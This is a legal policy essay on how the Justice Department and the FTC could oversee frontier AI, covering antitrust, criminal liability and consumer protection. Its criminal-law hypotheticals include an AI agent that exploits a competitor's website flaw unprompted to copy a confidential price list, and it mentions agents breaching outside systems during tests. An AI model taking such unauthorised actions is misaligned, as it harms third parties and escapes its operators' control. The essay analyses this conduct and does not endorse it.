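On January 9, 2026, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent all employees the Department of Justice's memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). It carried out a December 2025 executive order by creating a group whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of minimal regulation. The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. Its members come from the department's leadership offices,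 the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. The memorandum does not name the Antitrust or Criminal Division, although the attorney general may add other parts of the department. White House advisers help choose which laws to challenge.

The preemption argument is hard to make because Congress has passed no general AI statute for a state law to conflict with. The interstate commerce argument has also become harder since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though it mostly affected farmers in other states. Senate Democrats led by Ed Markey introduced a bill in December 2025 to block the order that led to the task force, according to PYMNTS's *Justice Department Forms AI Taskforce to Challenge State Regulations* (2026).

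Colorado has since repealed the rules on algorithmic decisions that the department had moved to challenge (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August 2026 the department sided with Elon Musk's xAI in its suit against Minnesota over the state's ban on "nudification" software, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views in someone else's case (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

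Wanting federal oversight of AI is consistent with opposing 50 different state laws. But the Justice Department has no AI rules of its own to replace the state laws it attacks, and its leaders have not asked for any. Attorney General Todd Blanche rejected new AI laws in September 2026 and pointed to those already in force (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*).

Those existing laws seem to be getting more attention. Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the department set up a second task force in November to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to serve as its main link to the president's Super Intelligence Force. The department now has one part that pursues people who misuse AI and another that helps developers avoid state regulation.

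Román was right that the department would follow the president, but that is an advantage only if the president wants strong oversight. The department also differs less from the FTC in this respect than it used to. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Trump v. Slaughter*. Steptoe notes that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has openly supported the president's power to remove commissioners at will.

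### An exclusive deal and a dangerous model

Two invented cases show how far antitrust law can deal with risks from AI.

In one hypothetical case, a developer's chatbot has 70% of the market, and the developer pays the makers of most phones not to install any other chatbot. The Justice Department would sue under the Sherman Act. It would first have to define the market, which the developer would probably argue also includes search engines and other software. The department would then try to prove that the developer has monopoly power and that the contracts keep rivals from reaching customers. The developer might reply that its payments make phones cheaper. If the department won, the judge could ban the exclusive contracts, much as Judge Amit Mehta did for Google's Gemini.

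If this chatbot also gave usable instructions for making nerve gas, that would play no part in the case. After the judgment, the developer could still sell the chatbot with that flaw, and phone makers could add several others that nobody has tested. Even on competition, antitrust law may have trouble keeping up. In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, Crane (2024) expects AI and other new technologies to erode the assumptions on which antitrust law rests.

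In the other case, a start-up with 2% of the market trains a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and plans to publish it for anyone to download. None of the three provisions applies, because the start-up has no agreement with its competitors, has no monopoly and is not buying another company. Even the offense of attempted monopolization requires a dangerous probability of success, which a company this small does not have. Releasing a capable model for free is also good for competition when the company is small.

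Market power would not change the result, because selling a dangerous product does not in itself shut out rivals. Antitrust law could even hinder efforts to contain the danger. If a larger competitor offered to buy the start-up and withdraw the model, the department would have reason to object under section 7, because buying a rival to shut down its product is a familiar way of reducing competition.

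A 1969 case better supports the view that antitrust can protect safety. The department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled through a consent order. If AI developers agreed to skip an expensive safety test so that none of them would lose sales by running it, the department could bring a similar case. But the case would depend on the agreement, and a developer that decided on its own to skip the test would not violate the Sherman Act.

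Gail Slater, then the assistant attorney general for antitrust, described a similarly limited role in a 2025 speech reported by the Dallas Express. She said that antitrust could give start-ups a fair chance, protect consumers' choices and stop particular kinds of anticompetitive conduct without broad regulation. This is a reasonable program for competition in AI, but it includes no plan for dangerous models.

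### Whether competition makes AI safer

Antitrust enforcers generally assume that competition benefits the public, but some people who worry about frontier models think competition makes the models more dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. Amodei runs Anthropic, which is in that race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, opposes letting the industry police itself but agrees with Amodei on this point. Karpf thinks a few unrestrained companies racing for market share and investors' money are likely to produce the worst outcomes.

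A developer six months ahead of its rivals can spend three months testing a new model and still release it first, but a developer with a one-month lead cannot. Successful antitrust enforcement tends to shrink such leads. It would also increase the number of frontier developers and so weaken one practical advantage of setting rules in advance, which is that there are few companies to inspect.

Competition can also improve safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. This is most likely to work when customers can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves. A bank choosing a coding assistant will avoid one that deletes its records, and the assistant's developer will lose sales until it fixes the fault. The bank has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a virus, and it would have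 trouble finding out. Competition therefore probably makes models safer for their buyers but does little to protect everyone else, and it may increase the risk to others by hurrying developers. This conclusion is based more on incentives than on measurements, and it would be weaker if customers began to demand independent safety tests.

### Agreements to slow down

If competition pushes developers to hurry, they might agree to slow down. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks. The paper also argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating even when it would clearly help.

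The antitrust risk of an agreement between AI companies depends on what they agree to do. If two companies test each other's models and share the results, neither has promised to sell less or work more slowly, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of such tests in August 2025 without any exemption. A joint pause in development is much riskier because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

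The main obstacle is a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider that defense, holding that under the rule of reason a company may argue that an agreement helps competition but not that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they defended a pause by saying that competition had made them careless.

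On September 12, 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued all four companies in federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They don't object to any company slowing down on its own. They will have difficulty proving an agreement, since courts do not normally infer one from competitors' similar behavior alone, and these executives were replying in public to a published essay. But a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of defending such a suit, whatever its merits.

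Amodei had foreseen the problem. According to Huamani, his essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover some of the companies' safety discussions, which officials would not have to join. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

The request was unpopular with Republicans in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, Huamani reports. Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for barriers against new competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious", according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October the administration was calling the effort "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern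 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request as a ruse but offered their own plan for organizing safety talks. Some senators were more sympathetic and had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill, Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

The suspicion is reasonable. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and a company in front has the most to gain if everyone agrees to hold their positions. That is a good reason not to let the companies set the terms by themselves, though it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

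Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law offers several ways to coordinate on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. One tool is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a planned action. A federal statute also limits damages to actual losses for some research ventures and standards bodies that notify the government in advance.

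The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. A business review letter would only partly reassure companies, because it states the department's intentions but does not stop private plaintiffs from suing for triple damages.

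One expert in the same survey objected that weighing lost competition against safety is "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies" and may conflict with the *Professional Engineers* decision. This is a concern for proposals to have antitrust enforcers oversee AI safety, because a lead agency for AI would have to make that judgment whenever a safety measure slowed developers down or kept a new company out.

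Another expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey called for regulation in advance rather than an exemption or reliance on the companies. A public rule would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. Even the plaintiffs in California don't object to the companies asking for regulation. Amodei has since moved in this direction. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles he now proposes for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its own successors. Ferguson's worry about new competitors would apply to such a law too, so lawmakers would have to make sure small companies could comply. The Justice Department could enforce a speed limit if Congress passed one, but it has no authority to write one itself.

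## What criminal law can do about dangerous models

Besides its antitrust powers, the Justice Department can prosecute crimes, which is another reason Román preferred it. The case for the department therefore depends partly on whether the developer of a dangerous model can be held criminally liable.

### What a prosecutor must prove

Most federal crimes require both an act that a statute forbids and a guilty state of mind. Suppose a developer sells a model that can break into banks. If the developer's chief executive wants customers to rob banks, she acts with intent. If she doesn't want that but is sure that one particular customer will do it, she acts with knowledge. If she has seen test results that point to the danger and ignores them, she is reckless. If she never thought to run the tests, she may be negligent, and negligence is seldom enough for a federal crime.

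A company has no mind of its own, so prosecutors rely on what its employees did and thought. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a company is liable for a federal crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had expressly forbidden the act. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in 1909, in a case against a railroad that had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company.

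Attribution is therefore rarely the hard part of a case against an AI developer, but it gets harder when the knowledge is spread across employees. One employee may know that the model can attack water utilities, while another knows that a customer keeps asking about them. The Congressional Research Service describes the law as less certain when prosecutors try to combine what several employees knew.

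### The federal hacking statute

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. 1030), which grew out of a 1984 statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) traces it partly to the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager gets into the computer that controls America's nuclear weapons and nearly starts a war. Congress responded to the threat of such break-ins, and the act still punishes people who attack computers but not those who build dangerous ones.

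The table simplifies the offenses in the U.S. Code and gives the longest prison term for a first offense.

| Subsection | What the person does | Mental state | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Obtains defense, diplomatic or nuclear secrets by unauthorized access and passes them on or keeps them | Knowing access, reason to believe the secrets could harm the US or help another country, and willful disclosure or retention | 10 years |
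| (a)(2) | Obtains information by unauthorized access | Intentional access | 1 year, or 5 if done for profit or to further another crime, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| (a)(3) | Enters a nonpublic federal computer | Intentional access | 1 year |
| (a)(4) | Obtains something of value by unauthorized access | Knowledge and intent to defraud | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sends a program or command that damages a computer | Knowing transmission and intent to cause damage | 10 years in serious cases, 20 for serious injury, life for a death |
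| (a)(5)(B) | Breaks in and causes damage | Intentional access and recklessness about the damage | 5 years in serious cases |
| (a)(5)(C) | Breaks in and causes damage and loss | Intentional access only | 1 year |
| (a)(6) | Traffics in passwords or similar information | Knowledge and intent to defraud | 1 year |
| (a)(7) | Makes threats or demands involving damage to a computer or theft of its data | Intent to extort | 5 years |

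The act protects practically any computer connected to the internet, and it punishes attempts and conspiracies too. But recklessness is enough only under (a)(5)(B), and only for the damage, so the intruder must still have broken in on purpose. A developer whose model helps a stranger break in has not itself accessed the computer, however careless its testing was. Victims can sue a hacker under the act, but not a company for negligent software design.

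A prosecutor might use section (a)(5)(A) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, since a developer that publishes a model for download is arguably transmitting a program. Intent would be difficult to prove, because one appeals court, according to the Congressional Research Service, required a "conscious purpose" of causing damage to the computer concerned.

The password offense, (a)(6), comes closer to covering the sale of a dangerous tool. It applies to passwords and "similar information" that gives access to a computer, which, according to a 1986 Senate report, Congress meant to include detailed instructions for breaking in. A capable model can write such instructions on demand. But the offense requires that the seller intend to defraud someone, and one federal court held that intent to defraud requires more than an intent to give another person improper access.

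Prosecutors have convicted makers of hacking tools under the act. One pleaded guilty in 2019 to creating and distributing Kronos, a program that attacked online banking. The Swedish co-creator of Blackshades received 57 months in prison for software that let buyers secretly control other people's computers. These products were made for crime, so a jury could easily infer what their makers wanted buyers to do. A jury would find it much harder to infer the same about a company whose model also writes tax software and summarizes medical papers.

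### Executive Order 14409 and the people who use AI

Section 4 of President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models and cybersecurity directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It also covers people who use AI during an intrusion to further another crime, and it expressly includes those who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. The section names the federal hacking statute, the wire fraud statute and 18 U.S.C. 1028, which covers identity document fraud.

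Section 4 affects how prosecutors spend their time. It creates no new crime, because only Congress can do that. It concerns people who use AI, so a company does not fall within it merely by building or selling a model that can break into computers.

A developer is also a user, though, when it runs its own agents, for instance in a test. Section 4 could then apply to it as to any other user. The access would still have to be illegal, so the prosecutor would need to prove one of the mental states in the hacking act.

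### Can prosecutors reach the developer?

Some argue that criminal law cannot deal with model-level risk because building a dangerous model is not a crime in itself, developers rarely intend the harm, and an accomplice must intend to help the criminal.

Federal criminal law largely does not forbid building a dangerous model. It forbids developing a biological agent for use as a weapon, but a model is not a biological agent. A 1999 statute forbids teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to serve a violent federal crime or knows that a particular student plans to use it for one. The Take It Down Act of 2025 deals directly with AI by making it a crime to publish fake sexual images of real people without their consent. It punishes the person who publishes the image, not the company that made the software.

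Export law is an exception. A company that willfully exports a product without a required license commits a crime, and the individuals responsible face up to 20 years in prison. If the Commerce Department had told a developer that its model needed a license, and the developer knowingly offered it abroad without one, prosecutors could charge the developer before anybody misused the model. They could do so only because another agency had first imposed the licensing requirement.

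Developers also rarely intend the harm. Recklessness would be a natural substitute for intent, since a developer that releases a model despite alarming test results has disregarded a known risk. But federal law has no general crime of reckless endangerment, and the federal manslaughter statute applies mainly to places such as federal land and ships at sea. Many states have broader laws on both, so a state prosecutor could have a better case than the Justice Department, though she would still have to show that the developer, and not only the criminal who used its model, caused the harm.

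Prosecutors might be able to use the doctrine of willful blindness against a developer that avoids learning incriminating facts. The Supreme Court explained in 2011 that people are willfully blind if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts then treat them as if they knew. A developer that suspects a large customer of running a ransomware business, and orders its staff not to look at the account, could be willfully blind. But the doctrine would not make it a crime to skip a test of a model's hacking ability. Even if a court treated the developer as knowing the result, knowing that one's model is dangerous is not a federal crime.

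Accomplice liability is the most plausible way to link a developer to a customer's crime. Anyone who aids a federal crime can be punished as if they had committed it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the accomplice must know of the crime in advance and intend to help it happen. In June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew to be selling to traffickers. The suit was civil, but the Court drew on the criminal rules on accomplices. A developer that merely knows that some of its many customers are hackers would have a similar defense.

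An older case is more useful to prosecutors. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company that had mailed a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The jury could infer that the company had joined his illegal business from the size of the orders and its efforts to encourage them. A jury might infer the same about a developer that kept serving a customer after its own logs had recorded hundreds of ransomware attacks. However, the Court stressed that morphine, unlike ordinary goods, was a restricted product, and Congress has not restricted the sale of AI models in that way.

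### The supermarket president

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors can in some cases convict an executive who neither took part in a crime nor knew about it. The leading case concerned John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. After federal inspectors found signs of rodents in an Acme warehouse in Baltimore, the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park, who left the matter to his subordinates. A few months later, inspectors found signs of rodents there again. A jury convicted Park under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the court fined him $250.

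The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under its test, the government must show that the executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. He can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Three justices dissented because the instructions did not require the jury to find even negligence.

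The doctrine seems to suit frontier AI because courts have applied it to people who stand in "responsible relation to a public danger", and the head of a frontier developer can order another safety test or cancel a release. But Park's conviction rested on duties that a regulatory statute had already created. The food law forbade companies from holding food in insanitary conditions, whether or not anyone fell ill, and its basic offense did not require a guilty state of mind. The Congressional Research Service explains that courts look for statutes like this, which regulate something dangerous and do not mention a state of mind.

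The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a poor fit because every offense in it requires proof of a mental state. No general federal statute forbids a company to keep or release a badly tested model, so a chief executive can hardly be guilty of failing to prevent the company from doing so.

Congress could change that by requiring developers to secure their models or report dangerous incidents, and making violations a crime without specifying a mental state. Prosecutors could then use *Park* against executives, and the penalties might well exceed $250. In 2016, an appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. *Park* therefore supports combining rules with prosecution more than it supports relying on the Justice Department alone.

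### Three invented cases

A man subscribes to a public model and tells it to break into a hospital's network, encrypt the patient records and demand a ransom. He has intentionally accessed a computer, damaged it and tried to extort money, so several of the offenses apply. If he recklessly causes a patient's death, he could spend his life in prison. He is responsible even though software did most of the work, because he told it what to do. Catching him is harder, particularly if he lives in a country that won't extradite him. The harm to the hospital doesn't by itself make the model's developer guilty of a crime.

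In another hypothetical case, a developer's tests show that its new model can guide a beginner through an attack on a water utility. The chief executive reads the results but releases the model anyway, because she thinks waiting would lose too many sales. A stranger then uses it to cut off a town's water. The chief executive's knowledge is easy to attribute to the company, and her decision looks reckless. But she and the company would probably avoid conviction under the federal hacking law, because the stranger made the intrusion and she did not intend an attack.

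They would face more legal risk if they had lied. If she had falsely told investors that the model passed its safety tests, prosecutors could consider securities or wire fraud charges. If the company had knowingly given CAISI false test results, they could consider a federal false-statement charge, even though the testing was voluntary. These charges would discourage lying to investors and the government, but they would not punish the release itself.

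The last case has no obvious culprit. A retailer asks an AI agent to find out what its competitors charge. Without anyone telling it to, the agent exploits a flaw in a competitor's website and copies a confidential price list. The hacking act requires someone to access the computer intentionally. No employee meant to do that, and the agent isn't a person whose state of mind a court could attribute to the retailer, so on these facts there is probably no crime.

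The retailer's legal position gets worse if a manager reads the agent's logs, sees the intrusion and runs the agent again because the price list was useful. The manager now arguably intends the next intrusion, and the company is liable through him. Intent to enter also decided the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program onto the early internet in 1988. The program spread much faster than he had expected and crashed computers across the country. Morris had not meant to do damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. An AI agent, by contrast, may break in without any human having decided that it should. The agents that breached outside systems during developers' tests in 2026 raise the same problem.

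### Federal cases in 2025 and 2026

Several prominent federal prosecutions involving AI had little to do with a model's capabilities. In April 2025, prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he advertised AI that completed purchases automatically while workers abroad were completing them by hand. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

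Two months later, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men, Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun, for allegedly conspiring to send servers containing advanced American AI technology to China. The charge, described in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), depends on export controls. Prosecutors did not have to show that the servers hurt anyone, because the alleged crime was breaking a rule made in advance.

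Criminal law applies more easily to fraud. *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (Kapko, 2026) reports that three men allegedly impersonated chief executives and lawyers to trick accounting staff into sending large wire transfers. Prosecutors can charge both this kind of scheme and voice-cloning scams under existing fraud law.

Computer intrusions are harder to solve. On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October to attack organizations around the world, including governments and law enforcement agencies. It announced no arrests or charges and identified no suspects, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Investigators may still have made progress, since they often keep a case secret until they can make an arrest. But the attacks had gone on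 for about two months, and criminal law is a weak deterrent if hackers don't expect to be caught.

### How prosecutors judge a company's use of AI

The department also influences companies it never charges, by telling them what it will consider when deciding whether to prosecute. In September 2024, it added AI to its handbook on corporate compliance programs. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* reports that prosecutors would ask whether a company had assessed the risks of its technology and taken steps to reduce them. In March 2026, the deputy attorney general issued a department-wide corporate enforcement policy for criminal cases. Under the policy, the department expects companies to find and address the root causes of misconduct, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

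On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced more detailed guidance for evaluating companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's AI task force, urged these companies to limit what their agents may do, monitor them in real time and welcome independent testing. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorized to do and how managers respond to incidents. Telling a system to "follow the law" is not enough to show that controls work. A company may get credit for a serious program even if it fails to prevent misconduct.

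The same memo confirms the limits of criminal law. Unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability, and prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness. The guidance creates no new legal obligations, and the department, which Román prefers as the lead agency, wrote that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Reuters' *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations* (2026) reports that Blanche had already told reporters in September that he did not think regulating AI was the department's role.

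The guidance may still improve safety by giving a developer's lawyers a good reason to ask for better logs and tighter limits on agents. Both could help the company if an employee or customer commits a crime. But prosecutors consider a company's compliance program only once there is a possible offense.

The department's incentives for companies to report themselves have the same gap, because they apply only to misconduct. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* describes a pilot program for companies that receive an internal complaint from a whistleblower. If the company reports the misconduct within 120 days and meets other conditions, prosecutors will presume that they should not charge it. If an engineer discovers that an unreleased model can help someone make a virus, the danger is far greater than that of most corporate fraud, but there may be no misconduct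 to report.

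## The Federal Trade Commission as AI overseer

Section 5 of the FTC Act covers much more conduct than criminal law. The FTC can win a case under it without proving a crime or any wrongful intent. Congress deliberately left "unfair" and "deceptive" undefined, and the commission and the courts have worked out their meaning case by case. Of the existing general laws, Section 5 therefore comes closest to covering AI as a whole. But apart from its ban on unfair methods of competition, which overlaps with antitrust law, Section 5 protects consumers, so it could miss a dangerous model that consumers don't use.

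### Deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, which the International Center for Law & Economics summarizes in comments to the commission. A company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of deceiving its customers. Workado sold software that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. Independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general writing, little better than chance. Few people would knowingly pay for that, so the claim was material to their decision to buy.

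The same test could apply to a frontier developer's promises about safety. Suppose a developer advertises that it checks every model for hacking ability before release, then skips the check to meet a deadline. A small clinic choosing an AI system might well care about the skipped check, and the FTC could sue before anyone used the model in an attack.

But the violation would be the broken promise, so a competitor that had never promised to test anything could release an equally dangerous model without deceiving anyone. If the FTC oversaw AI mainly on this basis, companies would have a good reason to remove safety commitments from their websites.

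### Unfairness and the unreleased model

The FTC can find a practice unfair regardless of what the company has said about it. Since 1994, the FTC Act has required the commission to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the injury outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition.

In a 1984 decision, the commission applied its unfairness test to a dangerous product, International Harvester's gasoline tractors. The tractors could spray hot fuel when a farmer loosened the fuel cap, and the fuel sometimes caught fire. The company knew about the hazard but did not warn farmers adequately. As Moriarty (2026) explains in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, the commission refused to call this silence deceptive, because almost any omission would then count as deception. It did find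 the silence unfair, because burns are a substantial injury, farmers could not avoid a danger they had never heard of, and a warning would have cost little.

A company can also act unfairly when someone else directly causes the harm. Neovi ran a website, Qchex, where people could create checks on a bank account without properly proving that the account was theirs. Over six years, users drew more than $400 million in checks on accounts that Neovi later froze for fraud. In 2010 a federal appeals court held Neovi responsible, even though the owners of the defrauded bank accounts had never dealt with the company. The case is probably the FTC's best precedent for acting against a developer when others use its AI model to attack people who aren't its customers.

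Suppose a developer has trained, but not released, a model that can break into hospital networks, and nobody outside the company has used it. Patients could not protect themselves from an attack on their hospital's computers, so the FTC could easily show that the injury was unavoidable. It would have much more trouble showing that an injury was likely. Qchex had already enabled thousands of frauds when the FTC sued, but this model will hurt nobody unless someone releases it, steals it or loses control of it.

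The FTC and the courts have disagreed about what "likely" means. In a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' records, the commission held in 2016 that a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large, even when its probability is low. A federal appeals court doubted this later that year, writing that it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. It eventually decided the case on other grounds. The disagreement matters a great deal for AI because a judge could find that an attack was not likely even when the expected loss was large. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack costing $100 billion, for example, is an expected loss of $100 million.

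The benefits are also hard to weigh. A model that can break into a hospital's network can also help the hospital find and repair its flaws, and the benefits of an unreleased model are as speculative as its harms. The FTC employs more than 75 economists with doctorates who are used to weighing a product's effects on consumers and competition. Estimating the chance that a model will help someone attack a hospital takes a different skill, and the commission has no program for testing dangerous capabilities.

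There must also be an unfair "act or practice". Guarding a capable model badly might be one, though merely possessing it hardly seems to be. The FTC has long treated careless data security as unfair, and an appeals court accepted this in 2015 in a case against the Wyndham hotel group. A developer that left a dangerous model where thieves could copy it would be in a similar position. However, unlike Wyndham's customers, who had given the company their payment card details, most people harmed by a stolen model would have entrusted nothing to its developer.

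If the developer planned to release the model, the commission could ask a judge to block the release, because the FTC Act allows an injunction against a company that is "about to violate" the law. The commission would first have to learn of the plan and then persuade the judge on all three parts of the unfairness test, perhaps within days.

### Investigations, orders and deleted models

Section 6(b) orders let the FTC learn about an industry long before it has a case, but the resulting studies are slow, and a frontier AI developer might release several models before one is finished. In 2024 the commission began a study of companies that use personal data to set individual prices. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell asked FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson when the final report would appear, and he could not say, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026).

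If the commission suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The company must hand over documents, answer questions in writing or send someone to testify, and a court can enforce the demand.

Many FTC investigations end in a consent order, often lasting 20 years. These orders are the closest the commission comes to supervising a company. A 2012 order settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. When the FTC later accused Facebook of breaking that order, the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion and accept new controls on how it handled data.

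The maximum penalty for breaking an FTC order is $53,088 per violation, a figure the agency set in January 2025. Each day of a continuing failure to comply counts as a separate violation. How much the penalty deters a developer depends on how a court counts violations. If a developer put off a safety test required by an order for 100 days, the maximum would be about $5.3 million, which is trivial for a frontier developer. If the developer misled a million users in breach of an order and the court counted each user as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum would be about $53 billion.

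Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the April hearing, thinks the commission uses consent orders to regulate indirectly. He said that companies settle to avoid the damage of a public fight and are then bound for decades by orders that "read more like legislation". The complaint has some merit, because no court tests the FTC's legal theory when a company settles.

When a company challenges an FTC order, courts can require the order to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court struck down the FTC's order against LabMD because it required the laboratory to run a reasonable security program without identifying any specific act to stop. An order requiring a developer to make its models reasonably safe would have the same defect. The FTC would need to specify tests and safeguards, but it would have few settled AI safety standards to draw on.

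The commission has also made companies delete their models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, settled charges in 2021 that it had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts. It had to delete the improperly kept photos and the algorithms it had built with those users' photos. The remedy takes away what a company gained by obtaining data illegally. It fits poorly when a developer obtained its data lawfully but the model's capabilities are dangerous, and it comes too late if outsiders have already downloaded the model.

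### Fines, refunds and rules

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Workado, for example, had to stop making unsupported claims and notify its customers, but paid no fine. Cantwell complained at the hearing about a settlement with the dating services Match and OkCupid, which she said had deceived users and violated their privacy. They paid no penalty or compensation, and the FTC only ordered them not to deceive people in the future.

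The commission can, however, seek penalties for a first offense if a company knowingly breaks one of its rules or does something it knows the FTC has already held illegal in a litigated case. Congress has also made some first offenses much easier to punish by defining them in narrower statutes that carry penalties, such as the one on children's online privacy. The Take It Down Act of 2025 did the same for platforms that fail to remove intimate images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request.

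In 2021, the Supreme Court made it harder for the FTC to obtain refunds for consumers. It unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which mentions only injunctions, does not let the commission make companies give up money they had taken from consumers. The FTC had used the section for that purpose for about 40 years. The case concerned Scott Tucker, a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion. The commission can still obtain refunds under other provisions, mainly when a company has broken a rule or a specific statute, or through a longer procedure for dishonest or fraudulent conduct.

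Commissioner Mark Meador told senators that the decision had left billions of dollars with wrongdoers. He said the FTC could not obtain millions of dollars for victims in a case against the owner of Pornhub over sexual material involving children and people who had not consented. He and Ferguson, both Republicans, asked Congress to restore the power. Cantwell, a Democrat, then reintroduced a bill to do so, according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026).

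A rule about AI would solve part of the problem, since the FTC could then seek both penalties and refunds from companies that broke it. But for most consumer protection rules, the commission must follow a 1975 statute that requires more steps than other agencies must take. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, lists an advance notice, a second notice, comment periods, two economic analyses and probably hearings on disputed facts. The FTC must also show that the practice is prevalent, which is hard when a danger may arise for the first time in a single model.

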